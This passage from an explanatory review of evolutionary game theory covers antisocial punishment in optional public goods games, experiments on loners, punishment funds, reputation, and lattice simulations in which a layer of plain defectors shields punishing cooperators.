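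The table of blocks shows why. Defectors can no longer punish loners, and loners can no longer punish cooperators, so only cooperators can still use punishment to keep out the strategy that would displace them. Defectors can still fine cooperators, but this does not help them keep their position, because it is loners who displace defectors in this cycle. Nor does it help antisocial punishers invade a population of punishing cooperators. A single antisocial punisher in a group of five receives 2.4, loses 4 in fines and spends 1.2 on punishing, which leaves it with −2.8. Both halves of the restriction matter. If loners could punish but not be punished, they could still keep cooperators out, and if defectors could punish loners who never punished, the cycle could still stall at defection.

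García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compared the three versions. With strong selection, the nine-strategy version produced as much cooperation as the original four strategies of Hauert and colleagues, while the 24-strategy version produced far less. They agree with Rand and Nowak that the original four are a biased choice, since two of the four contribute. They argue that a modeller should first say what the game represents. In a group hunt, for example, a person who stayed at home cannot tell who made an effort, and so cannot punish slackers or the hard-working. Whether the hunters can punish those who stayed at home depends on the situation.

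In some real cases, those who stay in a group clearly can punish those who leave. Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, give the example of Brexit, where the remaining members of the European Union could impose trade restrictions on the country that left. It is harder to think of cases in which those who leave punish the people who stay and contribute, and experiments are the best available evidence on whether anyone does.

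### What people who opt out do in experiments

Rand and Nowak predicted from their model that many low contributors in compulsory games would rather not play at all, and that these people do much of the punishing of high contributors. They tested both predictions in 2010 with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Groups of four played once, each player had 40 cents, and the computer doubled whatever the group contributed. Anyone could opt out for a fixed 50 cents, which is more than the 40 cents each player keeps if nobody contributes and less than the 80 cents each earns if everyone contributes everything.

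In the first experiment, 73 people played this optional game and then, without learning the result, a compulsory one with new partners. In the first game, 32 per cent opted out. In the compulsory game, those who had opted out contributed 20.4 cents on average, and the others 29.4 cents. Another 51 people played only the compulsory game and contributed about as much as the first group did overall, so playing the optional game first does not seem to have changed behaviour.

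The second experiment had 196 participants, a quarter of whom opted out of the first game. In the compulsory game that followed, players could pay 4 cents to take 12 from another player, or 8 cents to take 24. Each participant stated in advance how much they would punish someone who gave 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cents. On average, people who had opted out spent about 2.4 cents punishing each player who gave at least as much as they did, while the others spent about 1.2 cents. Those who had opted out also spent significantly more on punishing players who gave the full 40 cents, even after Rand and Nowak controlled for the punisher's own contribution. The two groups punished low contributors about equally.

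Both results agree with the predictions, but neither tests the strategy on which the model depends, in which loners stay out and then punish. In the experiment, people who wanted to stay out had to play, and they may have punished contributors because they resented being made to play. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that habits formed in optional games are not the only possible explanation, but their reanalysis of the sixteen-city data supports the idea that people bring such habits with them. In the first round, before anyone could retaliate, participants in Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk, Minsk, Samara and Muscat were not significantly less likely to punish people who had given at least as much as they had than people who had given less.

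Pancotto and colleagues repeated the test in person between 2015 and 2018 with 236 residents of several Italian towns, and let loners punish. The sample included more women, students and young people than the Italian population, but was much more varied than a university class. Groups of four again played with doubled contributions, and each player started with 40 tokens. Most participants played an optional and a compulsory game without punishment, then both kinds with punishment. A group of 60 skipped the first optional game.

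People who opted out (loners) contributed less than others when they had to play, as in the online experiment. With punishment available, they gave 23.9 tokens and the others 28.3. But in the optional game, loners spent very little on antisocial punishment, the punishing of high contributors. Most of the punishment of people who gave everything came from free riders, who took part but gave little or nothing. These free riders punished more severely as the target's contribution rose above 20 tokens. Pancotto and colleagues conclude that loners avoid every kind of participation when they can.

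A difference in the payoff for opting out may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In Italy, opting out paid 40 tokens, exactly what a free rider keeps if nobody contributes. Before punishment, opting out could therefore never pay more than free riding, so the cycle's step from defectors to loners was missing. Only 12 of 176 people opted out of the first game, and 38 of 236 opted out of the optional game with punishment, both smaller shares than online. The Italian loners may have been unusually wary of other people, while the online loners included people who preferred a safe 50 cents to the risk of getting less.

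Even so, the Italian results count against one part of Rand and Nowak's model and support another. Loners hardly punished contributors, which suggests that García and Traulsen were right to doubt that they would. People did punish loners, about as severely as they punished low contributors. But high contributors punished most severely, whereas in the model defectors need to punish loners to keep them out.

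### When players often try strategies at random

Leaving loners alone restores cooperation only if random switches of strategy (mutations) are rare. Hauser and colleagues simulated the nine strategies and found that cooperation no longer did well once mutations were common enough.

The reason is easiest to see when nearly every change of strategy is random, so that all nine strategies are equally common. Four of the nine punish contributors and four punish defectors. With their values of r = 3, σ = 1, γ = 0.3 and β = 1, a player in the game meets four others and loses on average about 1.8 in fines and 0.5 in punishing. Contributors and defectors lose the same amount, so punishment again gives neither an advantage over the other. Loners lose nothing. In a large population, the average payoffs are about −1.5 for contributors, −1.1 for defectors and 1 for loners.

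Punishment therefore reduces cooperation compared with no punishment, and heavier fines reduce it further. In the 24-strategy game, frequent mutation affects loners as much as everybody else, but in this game, the exemption that protects cooperation when mutations are rare rewards staying out when they are frequent. In simulations with a fairly high mutation rate, defectors also remained more common than contributors whether selection was ten times weaker or ten times stronger.

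Hauser and colleagues did not work out how common mutation has to be before cooperation fails, or how that limit depends on r and the fines. They cite work suggesting that much of the play in cooperation experiments is random. Rand and Nowak use rare mutation to represent genetic evolution and slow changes in social norms. If so, leaving loners alone could support cooperation over generations, but would do little to support it among people who are still trying out strategies.

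### Hidden and visible punishment funds

The punishment funds that García and Traulsen modelled in 2019 do not punish loners either, who earn 1 whatever the others do and cannot support a fund. Hidden antisocial funds still reduced cooperation by about six percentage points, while loners increased from 44 to 46 per cent of the population and defection increased by about four points. These simulations had rare mutations, a population of 50 and very strong selection.

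Without antisocial funds, the population mostly followed two cycles:

- loners → cooperators → defectors → loners
- loners → supporters of the prosocial fund → cooperators → defectors → loners

Antisocial funds added two more:

- loners → cooperators → supporters of the antisocial fund → loners
- loners → cooperators → supporters of the antisocial fund → defectors → loners

In a group with four cooperators, a lone supporter of an antisocial fund receives 3 from their contributions and keeps 2.3 after paying the fee of 0.7. A plain defector would keep the full 3, but members of a group of five cooperators earn only 2 each, so 2.3 is enough for the supporter to spread. Each of the four cooperators also loses 1.5 to the fund. Both plain defectors and supporters of the fund can therefore replace cooperators.

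The effect of antisocial funds can be roughly estimated by assuming that mutations are rare, that a mutant who earns more always takes over, and that a lone contributor among loners succeeds half of the time, as in the model of Sigmund and colleagues. Without antisocial funds, the population consists of ordinary cooperators or supporters of the prosocial fund for 3/7 of the time, or 43 per cent. Antisocial funds reduce this to a third, because ordinary cooperators last only half as long. In the simulations, where takeovers are less certain, the fall was smaller.

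Visible funds remove this threat, because cooperation then rests on the mixture of supporters and opportunists. A short calculation gives their shares in groups of n players, if one supporter is enough to set up a fund and each contribution is c. A supporter always earns rc − c − γ. An opportunist earns rc − c if at least one of the other n − 1 players is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the chance that all the others are opportunists is x^(n−1), so an opportunist earns on average

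(rc − c)(1 − x^(n−1)).

The two earn the same when (rc − c)x^(n−1) = γ, which gives

x* = (γ/(rc − c))^(1/(n−1)).

With γ = 0.7, r = 3, c = 1 and n = 5, the fraction in brackets is 0.7/2 = 0.35. Its fourth root, about 0.77, is the share of opportunists. The other 23 per cent are supporters, the minority in García and Traulsen's simulations. The mixture is stable because when opportunists become more common, they are more often in groups without a fund and earn less. A group has no fund only if all five members are opportunists, which happens with probability 0.77⁵, or 27 per cent, so 73 per cent of groups cooperate.

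The same formula implies that larger groups need a smaller share of supporters. With 20 players per group, it is enough for 5 per cent of the population to be supporters, and 67 per cent of groups then have a fund. The share of groups with a fund does not fall below 65 per cent, however large the groups become. These results assume that a single supporter can pay for a fund covering the whole group at the same fee of 0.7, which becomes less plausible as groups grow.

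Antisocial funds appeared in the cycles because their supporters could exploit cooperators who contributed unconditionally. These cooperators cannot spread in the mixture, since opportunists exploit them in every group without a fund. Defectors who ignore the fund cannot spread either, since they lose at least 1.5 in fines, more than they save by not contributing. There is therefore no path from cooperation to defection, and the population stays in the mixture instead of cycling. García and Traulsen confirmed this by letting all 65 possible strategies compete. The population spent the vast majority of its time in mixtures of this kind. Strategies still replaced one another, but only with others that behave the same way while the mixture lasts.

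### Reputation in the optional game

Players can learn from visible funds what will happen to them if they defect, and from reputation how the other members of their group have behaved. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* adds reputation to a game in which, as in Rand and Nowak's model, everybody can punish everybody, including loners.

The population has 1,000 players, who meet in groups of five and stay together for eleven rounds on average. After each round, everybody learns what each player did. Contributors always receive a reputation of 1. Defectors and loners each receive 0 or −1, depending on the social norm, and the paper compares all four norms. A player's strategy can depend on the average reputation of the other group members. For example, a player may contribute if the average is above 0 and stay out otherwise. There are 11 such rules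 for choosing an action and eight combinations of punishment, which gives 88 strategies.

Without punishment or reputation, players contributed about 20 per cent of the time, defected about as often and stayed out about half the time. Punishment alone made both contributing and defecting rarer and staying out more common. Reputation alone raised cooperation to about 40 per cent, but only under the norm that gives defectors a worse reputation than loners. Two strategies then dominated, one that contributed in reputable groups and one that defected in them. Both stayed out of disreputable groups. The familiar cycle continued, with staying out as a fallback for both strategies. Under the other three norms, cooperation was no higher than without reputation. If loners look as bad as defectors, conditional cooperators cannot tell whether a group contains people who would exploit them or people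 who merely stayed out.

When reputation and punishment were combined, contributing became the most common action and few players stayed out. The same happened, to a lesser extent, under the norms that treat loners and defectors alike. The only exception was when loners had the worst reputation, in which case most of the population stayed out.

Among players using each of the five most common strategies, between 75 and 81 per cent punished nobody, and most of the rest punished defectors, loners or both. No variant that punished contributors exceeded about 1 per cent. Antisocial punishment can protect defectors and loners from players who always contribute but, according to the paper, not from players who contribute only in reputable groups. The few prosocial punishers still mattered, since there was less cooperation when mutations were less frequent and produced fewer new punishers.

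This last result shows how much the model relies on random switching, which accounted for one update in ten in the main simulations. Hauser and colleagues found that switching at such rates cancels the benefit of punishment when all strategies are available, so the choice of strategies matters especially here. The model excludes rules described in the paper as counterintuitive, such as contributing only in disreputable groups. As a result, five of its 11 rules have players contribute in a reputable group, three have them defect and three have them stay out. Random switching therefore produces more contributors than defectors before selection has any effect, which is the bias García and Traulsen warned about in 2025.

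The model also assumes that everybody knows every reputation without error. In Hilbe and Traulsen's two-player game, frequent errors let defectors take over. It is an open question whether conditional cooperators could withstand similar errors in this model, with antisocial punishment and the option to leave.

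## Antisocial punishment on a lattice

When groups form at random, punishing cooperators (P_C) must be common in the whole population before they can displace defectors, and antisocial punishment raises the share they need when it takes little from the punisher's payoff. On a lattice, where players meet only their neighbours, they may only need to be common locally. Punishing cooperators did well in lattice simulations by Helbing and colleagues, but players there could not fine contributors. Two teams later allowed such fines and reached very different conclusions.

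### Punishing a neighbour in a two-player game

Nakamaru and Iwasa (2006), in *The coevolution of altruism and punishment*, simulated cooperators and defectors, where some of each punished defectors and the rest punished nobody. On a lattice, defectors who punished other defectors helped punishing cooperators spread, while cooperators who did not punish hindered that spread.

In *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*, Nakamaru, Rand and colleagues (2010) let players punish cooperators as well as defectors. Each player plays the prisoner's dilemma, in effect a two-player public goods game, with its immediate neighbours and competes only with them. Antisocial punishment could then evolve, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation. According to Hauser and colleagues, who also include Rand, mutants who cooperate can no longer invade a population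 of defectors when antisocial punishment is possible.

Armao's undergraduate thesis on joint work by the same team, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment* (2009), describes the game for randomly formed groups. A cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. Each player can then give up γ to take β from the other, so the fine and cost here are per act. The eight strategies are those of Hauser and colleagues, and some of them punish their own kind.

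The thesis compares the replicator equation with viability updating, the rule Nakamaru and colleagues used on the lattice. Under viability updating, a randomly chosen player is more likely to give up their strategy the less they have earned. A player who gives up their strategy copies a random member of the group they played in, regardless of what that member earned. A strategy can therefore spread by making others poorer. Armao shows that a defector who fines other defectors can spread among plain defectors if the fine is more than z times the cost of imposing it, where z is the number of partners. Under the replicator equation this defector would die out, because punishing lowers its payoff.

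The same reasoning shows why antisocial punishment matters so much. A lone punishing cooperator among plain defectors pays c and γ in each of its z games, so it earns −z(c + γ). A defector who has this newcomer as one of its z partners earns b − β. The newcomer can spread if

β > b + z(c + γ).

With b = 3, c = γ = 1 and four partners, the fine must exceed 11. If all the defectors punish cooperators, the newcomer earns −z(c + γ + β) and the defector earns b − β − γ. Raising the fine now lowers the newcomer's payoff z times as much as the defector's, so no fine is large enough.

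With c = γ = 1 and z = 4, Nakamaru and Iwasa had found ranges of b and β in which P_C was the only strategy that no other could invade. Armao found that with all eight strategies, the only strategy that could resist invasion in these ranges was a defector that punishes everybody, including others like itself. P_C could resist invasion only in a relatively small part of the range of b and β, and wherever it could, at least one other strategy could too.

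### When clusters alone sustain cooperation

Szolnoki and Perc returned to the question with the public goods game on the square lattice, where β and γ are again maxima per group. The four payoffs and the Fermi rule with K = 0.5 are those given at the outset. Both kinds of punisher impose the same fine and bear the same cost, so neither has a built-in advantage, and players never switch to a strategy at random. Each simulation started with the four strategies placed at random in equal numbers. Lattices had 400 to 6,000 sites on a side (160,000 to 36 million players), and runs lasted ten thousand to a million rounds.

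At r = 3.8, clusters of cooperators can survive without punishment, and antisocial punishment has little effect. With a punishment cost of γ = 0.4, non-punishing cooperators and non-punishing defectors coexist as long as the fine β is small. At β = 0.229, punishing cooperators suddenly replace the non-punishing ones. As the fine rises further, defectors decline, and they disappear at β = 0.361. Helbing and colleagues had found the same sequence when only defectors could be punished. Antisocial punishers do not survive at any fine.

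Antisocial punishers survive only if the cost of punishing is close to zero. With γ = 0.02, the sequence is the same except in a narrow range of fines that begins at β = 0.284, where antisocial punishers suddenly replace plain defectors and coexist with punishing cooperators. The share of punishing cooperators dips slightly at that point but recovers as the fine rises, and they soon fill the lattice.

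The payoffs suggest why the window is so small. On a straight front between contributors and defectors, each defector meets seven contributors across its five groups, counting a contributor once for each group they share. An antisocial punisher there loses 7γ/4, or 1.75γ, by punishing them, which is 0.70 at γ = 0.4 but 0.035 at γ = 0.02. Each punishing cooperator on the other side loses 1.75β, or about 0.5 at β = 0.284. At γ = 0.02, a territory of antisocial punishers can therefore defend itself better than a territory of plain defectors, with almost no loss of payoff from punishing. Punishing cooperators displace ordinary ones in a similar way, by doing better against defectors in territories of their own, and Szolnoki and Perc describe the two sudden changes as qualitatively identical.

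They conclude that where conditions favour cooperation, punishing cooperators need not fear retaliation from defectors. This goes a little further than the model, in which antisocial punishers fine all cooperators rather than retaliating against those who punish. If they fined only those who punish, ordinary cooperators would escape the fines and could gain ground on punishing cooperators.

### When clusters are too weak

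At r = 3.0, ordinary cooperators die out on the lattice, so contributors need punishment to survive. Szolnoki and Perc began by simulating only punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers. The punishing cooperators lost at every combination of β and γ.

In a group with only these two strategies, a punishing cooperator loses β/4 in fines and γ/4 in punishment costs for each antisocial punisher, and an antisocial punisher loses the same for each punishing cooperator. Punishment therefore affects both strategies' payoffs only through the sum β + γ. The table gives the contributor's total payoff minus that of the non-contributor next to it at a border, for r = 3, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36.

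| Position | C against D | P_C against D | P_C against P_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight front | +1.60 | +2.37 | +1.60 |
| Contributor one step ahead of the front | −3.20 | −2.57 | −4.36 |
| Non-contributor one step ahead of the front | −3.20 | −1.41 | −2.04 |

Punishment improves the contributor's position against plain defectors in all three cases. Against antisocial punishers, it changes nothing on a straight front, and it makes a step forward harder by the same amount, 1.16, for contributors and defectors. On average, punishing cooperators are therefore no better off than ordinary cooperators who face plain defectors. These three positions do not determine the outcome on a whole lattice, but they agree with the simulations.

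When all four strategies are present, punishing cooperators take over the entire lattice at r = 3.0 in a sizeable range of β and γ, although they would lose to antisocial punishers if only those two strategies were present. Ordinary cooperators still die out.

### A layer of plain defectors

Plain defectors change the outcome because they free-ride on antisocial punishers. In a group with two punishing cooperators, punishing reduces an antisocial punisher's payoff by 2γ/4, which is 0.18 at γ = 0.36, and a plain defector avoids this loss.

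The savings add up over the five groups. On a straight front with punishing cooperators, a plain defector earns 2.80 and an antisocial punisher beside it earns 2.17. When the two are compared under the Fermi rule, the antisocial punisher copies the defector with probability 0.78, and the reverse happens with probability 0.22. Plain defectors therefore displace antisocial punishers along the edge of a cluster of punishing cooperators. The punishing cooperators then displace the plain defectors, although they could not displace the antisocial punishers.

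A thin layer of plain defectors therefore forms around the cluster and keeps antisocial punishers away from it. Szolnoki and Perc call the layer active because it moves outward as the cluster grows. Payoff differences drive this process. An antisocial punisher behind a single row of plain defectors shares only one group with one punishing cooperator and earns 0.31. The defector in front of it earns 2.80 by exploiting the cluster, so the antisocial punisher almost always copies the defector when the two are compared.

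This happens only close to the cluster. Three or more sites away from the nearest contributor, plain defectors and antisocial punishers both earn nothing and replace each other at random. The outer edge of a thick layer therefore has no tendency to advance, while punishing cooperators keep invading its inner edge. Once the layer is thin, its outer edge starts to advance again.

A new cluster has to start among plain defectors. The next table gives total payoffs for a square block of nine punishing cooperators, again with r = 3, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36.

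| Player | Block surrounded by D | Block surrounded by P_D |
|---|---|---|
| P_C in the middle of a side | 3.79 | 1.99 |
| Non-contributor facing it | 2.80 | 2.17 |
| P_C at a corner | 1.72 | −0.68 |
| Non-contributor facing it | 2.00 | 1.55 |

The block can expand from the middle of its sides when surrounded by plain defectors and is only slightly weaker at the corners, but it is weaker everywhere when surrounded by antisocial punishers.

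#### The two runs

Szolnoki and Perc show one run with these same values, from a random start on an 800 by 800 lattice. Punishing cooperators start out earning the least. Among equal numbers of all four strategies, a plain defector earns on average 0.9 more than an antisocial punisher, 2.0 more than an ordinary cooperator and 2.9 more than a punishing cooperator. Ordinary cooperators soon disappeared, and punishing cooperators survived only in a tiny cluster that happened to lie inside a region of plain defectors. Plain defectors and antisocial punishers held the rest of the lattice, in regions that slowly merged into larger ones. The cluster then grew behind its protective layer of plain defectors until the antisocial punishers were gone. Without them, the layer gave way too, and punishing cooperators filled the lattice within 6,000 rounds.

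In another run, the researchers set the starting positions by hand to isolate the effect of the layer. On a 200 by 200 lattice full of antisocial punishers, they placed a large unprotected block of punishing cooperators and, in another corner, a small block of them surrounded by a thin layer of plain defectors. The fine was again 0.8 and the cost 0.3. The large block shrank while the small one grew, and after 2,000 rounds punishing cooperators filled the lattice. Size therefore did not protect a cluster in direct contact with antisocial punishers, at least on this scale.

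In a well-mixed population, this free riding does not help contributors, because a small minority of punishing cooperators faces defectors everywhere. On the lattice, a cluster that makes up a tiny part of the population can still have enough punishers at its edge to drive the defectors back.

### Why punishment must not be too cheap

The layer works only if punishing is fairly costly relative to the fine. At very low costs, plain defectors save almost nothing by not punishing. With γ = 0.04, they save only 0.07 on a straight front, so they are just 15 per cent more likely to spread into antisocial punishers than antisocial punishers are to spread into them. Antisocial punishers that reach the edge of the cluster therefore tend to stay there and can attack it directly.

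A very high cost is no better, because punishing cooperators also bear it. The table shows both effects on a straight front, with r = 3 and β = 0.8.

| Punishment cost γ | D earns more than P_D by | P_C earns more than D by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.07 | 2.93 |
| 0.36 | 0.63 | 2.37 |
| 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

If punishing costs as much as the fine, punishing cooperators earn only 1.60 more than plain defectors, the same lead that ordinary cooperators have without punishment. At r = 3.0, that lead is too small for a cluster to survive. Punishing cooperators therefore need a cost high enough for plain defectors to displace antisocial punishers, but low enough for punishing cooperators to displace plain defectors.

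In the simulations, both kinds of contributor quickly die out if the cost of punishing is too high relative to the fine. Plain defectors and antisocial punishers then drift until only one is left, more often plain defectors, since they are usually more common by then. At somewhat lower costs, punishing cooperators take over. At still lower costs, they coexist with plain defectors and antisocial punishers in a continuing cycle. As the cost falls further, antisocial punishers eventually win outright.

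This reverses the usual advice that punishment works best when punishers give up little payoff and their targets lose a lot. A small loss to the punisher helps punishing cooperators against plain defectors, but it also lets antisocial punishers punish contributors without falling behind other defectors.

Szolnoki and Perc report that as r falls, contributors need higher fines at a given cost, but that a heavy enough fine works however low r is. They contrast this with their earlier lattice study of rewards, in which cooperators could pay to reward cooperators and defectors could pay to reward defectors. In that study, cooperation failed below a certain r however effective the rewards were.

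Laboratory games are harder than either of the two cases mapped in detail. In the sixteen-city experiments, a contributor got back 0.4 of each token, which corresponds to r = 2 in a group of five. Punishers there paid a third of what their targets lost, compared with 45 per cent in the random-start run and 37.5 per cent in the prepared one. These ratios are fairly close, but the outcome also depends on r and the size of the fine, so we can't infer from them which side would win on a lattice with the laboratory's payoffs.

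### How far the two studies conflict

Szolnoki and Perc had taken the opposite view earlier the same year. In *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review they wrote with Rand and others, they concluded that antisocial punishment "renders the concept of sanctioning ineffective". The main evidence they reviewed came from optional games with randomly formed groups, where no protective layer can form.

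The 2010 lattice study by Nakamaru and colleagues conflicts less with Szolnoki and Perc's results than it seems to, since the two studies partly address different questions. Nakamaru and colleagues found that cooperative mutants could not invade a population of defectors. The payoffs of the public goods game lead to the same conclusion for a single mutant. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36, a lone punishing cooperator among plain defectors earns −3.8 and its neighbours earn 0.8, so a neighbour comparing payoffs with it would copy it about once in 10,000 times. Among antisocial punishers, it earns −7.8 and its neighbours earn 0.62, so a neighbour would copy it about once in 20 million times. Szolnoki and Perc show that a cluster can win, but they do not show that a single player can start one.

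#### The update rule and the game

Harming neighbours is especially useful under viability updating, which might explain why antisocial punishment did so well in the 2010 study. Szolnoki and Perc tested this by replacing their imitation rule with viability updating. The fronts became ragged and the lattice took longer to reach its final state, but it followed the same course to the same outcome, so the update rule alone does not explain why the two studies' results differ.

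This check does not cover every difference between the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player meets only its four neighbours, whereas in the public goods game it also shares groups with players two sites away, and the players just outside a thin layer still pay to punish the cluster inside it. The game in Armao's thesis also includes defectors who punish everybody, whom Szolnoki and Perc left out. Such defectors would fine the plain defectors in the layer as well as the contributors behind it, and under viability updating they were the most robust strategy in much of the range that Armao studied. These two studies do not show whether a protective layer would survive them.

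#### Lattice size and starting state

Szolnoki and Perc mainly blame the size of the lattice. On a small lattice, punishing cooperators will probably die out by chance in the early collapse, before any cluster can form in the right place. The simulation then ends in a state that would not be stable in a larger population, or in one that depends heavily on the initial number of players of each type. They note that the 2010 study reported this dependence, which they regard as an effect of finite size. In their view, a stable state needs to emerge only once, somewhere on the lattice, because it can then spread everywhere else.

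A larger lattice is more likely to start with a solid block of punishing cooperators. If the four strategies start at random in equal numbers, the chance that a given three-by-three square contains only punishing cooperators is one in 4⁹, or about one in 262,000. A lattice of 800 by 800 sites starts with 2.4 such blocks on average and a lattice of 6,000 by 6,000 with 137, while only about one in 26 lattices of 100 by 100 has any. Clusters can also form or break up during the first rounds, so these counts don't predict which runs succeed, but they show why 640,000 players were barely enough in the run Szolnoki and Perc show. They say that for some parameter values even 36 million can be too few.

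This argument is sound as a method for finding the long-run state of a very large population, but weaker as a guide to human societies, many of which were small for most of their history. In a village of a few hundred people, a strategy can die out by accident, and a model that ends in defection because the last punishing cooperator disappeared may describe that village correctly. Szolnoki and Perc themselves call the surviving cluster lucky. Their model also never reintroduces a strategy that has died out, and even if it did, a single newcomer would have very poor odds.

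The objection is weaker for a large society made up of small overlapping groups. Each group on the lattice has only five players, and each player deals with just twelve others, so only the connected population has to be large. The ties between neighbours still have to be stable, and the takeover took up to 6,000 rounds in the random run, which would be up to 500 years if people reconsidered their behaviour once a month.

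Szolnoki and Perc deal with the problem of luck by preparing the starting state. In a random mixture, a strategy may die out before the combination in which it does well has formed, so they place sizeable patches of each strategy on the lattice and let the patches compete. This worked even with 40,000 players in the run with the protected block. The method shows which combination wins once all of them exist, but not how often the winning one would arise unaided. A real-world equivalent would be a group of punishing cooperators moving together into a region of plain defectors. If they moved into a region of antisocial punishers, they would be in the position of the large block that shrank.

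The starting state may matter in other models too. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, players can punish to different degrees, and a mutant usually differs only slightly from its parent. Mutation therefore does not turn a player who never punishes directly into a severe punisher, as it can in models with a few fixed strategies. A mathematical analysis of the model showed that cooperation and punishment do not evolve if players are antisocial punishers to a fixed degree. But according to the paper, if antisocial punishment could also evolve gradually, the result should depend on the initial level of punishment and the size of mutations. A population that starts out punishing defectors strongly might never produce many antisocial punishers, whereas they make up a quarter of the initial population in Szolnoki and Perc's lattice simulations.

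## The cycle of defectors, antisocial punishers and punishing cooperators

At r = 3.0 on the square lattice, punishing cooperators (P_C) take over when punishing costs a fair fraction of the fine, and antisocial punishers (P_D) take over when it costs almost nothing. At costs in between, both survive alongside plain defectors (D), and each of the three strategies keeps invading one of the others. Szolnoki and Perc call this the D + P_D + P_C phase. Ordinary cooperators are absent because they die out early.

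### Why each strategy beats the next

Antisocial punishers (P_D) displace punishing cooperators (P_C) because r is low. On a straight front between them, their fines cancel out, which leaves P_C with a payoff lead of 11r/5 − 5. That lead would be 3.36 at r = 3.8 but is only 1.60 at r = 3.0, too little to make up for the ground P_C loses wherever the front is uneven.

Punishing cooperators (P_C) displace plain defectors (D) because plain defectors pay fines and impose none. Szolnoki and Perc illustrate the cycle with a fine of β = 0.52 and a punishment cost of γ = 0.065. At these values, a punishing cooperator on a straight front earns 2.40 more than the plain defector facing it.

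Plain defectors (D) displace antisocial punishers (P_D) because they exploit the same contributors without giving up payoff to punish them. Their payoff advantage is small, 0.11 on a straight front with P_C, so when a neighbouring D and P_D compare payoffs, D is about 26 per cent more likely to spread than P_D.

Plain defectors have that advantage over antisocial punishers only within two sites of a punishing cooperator (P_C). They therefore cannot drive out antisocial punishers without help from P_C, the strategy that displaces them next. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, paper beats rock whether or not anyone is playing scissors. The cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners works the same way, since loners beat defectors even after the last cooperator has gone.

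### Measuring the invasions

Szolnoki and Perc measured how fast each strategy advances by starting simulations with straight borders between strategies and tracking each strategy's share of the lattice. For example, suppose two strategies each hold half of a lattice 1,000 sites wide. They meet at two borders because the lattice's opposite edges join. If one strategy grows from 50 to 54 per cent in 200 rounds, it gains 40 columns, 20 at each border, so each border moves 0.1 sites per round.

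This works for P_D against P_C and for P_C against D, but for D against P_D it would give a speed of zero, because the two do equally well when no contributor is near. Szolnoki and Perc therefore placed strips of D, five sites wide, between regions of P_C and regions of P_D. Two players share a group only if they are at most two sites apart, so punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers cannot fine each other at the start. They then measured how fast D moves into P_D territory with P_C following behind, and called this an "effective" invasion.

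Like the protective layer, the strip of D advances at its outer edge only once P_C has narrowed it. When two rows are left, the outer row of D earns 0.4 at a fine of 0.8, while the antisocial punishers next to it still earn nothing. D can therefore never get far ahead of P_C, and its measured speed depends partly on how quickly P_C follows.

The table gives the results for r = 3.0 and β = 0.8.

| Invasion | Starting position | Effect of a higher γ |
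|---|---|---|
| P_D into P_C | Direct border | Slightly slower |
| P_C into D | Direct border | Slower |
| D into P_D | Strip of D between P_C and P_D | Faster |

All three rates stay positive over the range of γ that Szolnoki and Perc studied. P_C advances more slowly into D because it alone loses payoff by punishing at that border. D advances faster into P_D because it saves more by not punishing.

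The slight slowing of P_D against P_C is harder to explain, since both sides lose the same amount to punishment. A defector one step ahead of the front earns 3.20 − (β + γ) more than the contributor beside it, or 2.36 at γ = 0.04 and 2.04 at γ = 0.36. Punishment widens the deficit of a contributor one step ahead by the same amount that it cuts this advantage. Advancing therefore becomes harder for both sides, which slows the border without reversing it. Szolnoki and Perc explain more generally that as punishment takes up more of both players' payoffs, the difference that contributing makes matters less.

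### Why costlier punishment helps the punishing cooperators

In the simulations, a higher γ helps punishing cooperators (P_C), and a high enough γ lets them take over completely, although from the rates alone one would expect it to help plain defectors (D) and hurt P_C. This happens because speeding up one member of a cycle benefits the strategy that invades it. A higher γ speeds up D, which P_C invades, while a lower γ speeds up P_C, which P_D invades.

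In an ordinary cycle of three strategies, each strategy's long-run share is proportional to the invasion rate between the other two. The share of P_C therefore depends on how fast D invades P_D. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that P_D invades P_C at rate 1, P_C invades D at rate 2 and D invades P_D at rate 1. The shares are then 25 per cent P_C, 25 per cent D and 50 per cent P_D. If a higher γ changes these rates to 0.9, 1.7 and 1.4, P_C rises to 35 per cent, although it now invades D more slowly. P_D falls to 42.5 per cent. D also falls, to 22.5 per cent, although it is the only strategy that now invades faster.

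Szolnoki and Perc report that the shares in their simulations change much as they do in rock-paper-scissors. The formula predicts the share of plain defectors less well. It makes their share proportional to the rate at which P_D invades P_C, so they could be very rare only if that rate were far below the other two. In some simulations, though, they nearly went extinct. I think this is mainly because plain defectors gain ground only along the edge of P_C, which keeps invading them from behind. In an ordinary cycle, a strategy can spread deep into the territory of its prey and build up a large population there.

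### The same invasions in a different balance

P_C takes over at higher costs through the same invasions. In the run with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36, plain defectors spread into P_D fast enough to keep a closed layer around the surviving cluster, so P_D had no direct border with P_C and could not beat it.

Lowering the punishment cost γ slows the outer edge of the layer and speeds up P_C on the inside, so the layer thins and breaks. Antisocial punishers then reach the cluster through the gaps and start to take it over, while P_C keeps advancing where the layer still holds. This creates a moving band of P_C with a strip of D in front and P_D behind. The band widens or narrows depending on whether its front or its rear moves faster. At moderate γ, neither widening nor narrowing prevails everywhere. When γ is close to zero, D hardly invades P_D, and antisocial punishers take over the whole lattice.

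In this model, then, the cycle only partly rescues cooperation. Plain defectors keep P_C alive at costs too low for it to take over, whereas without them P_D would eliminate P_C at any cost and any fine. But P_C later loses any territory it wins, and cooperation becomes universal only when γ is high enough to end the cycle.

### Scarce defectors and large lattices

To show the cycle, Szolnoki and Perc simulated a 100 by 100 lattice for 16,000 rounds at β = 0.52 and γ = 0.065. They started with large patches of all four strategies because P_C could easily have died out from a random start. Contributors and non-contributors took turns occupying most of the lattice.

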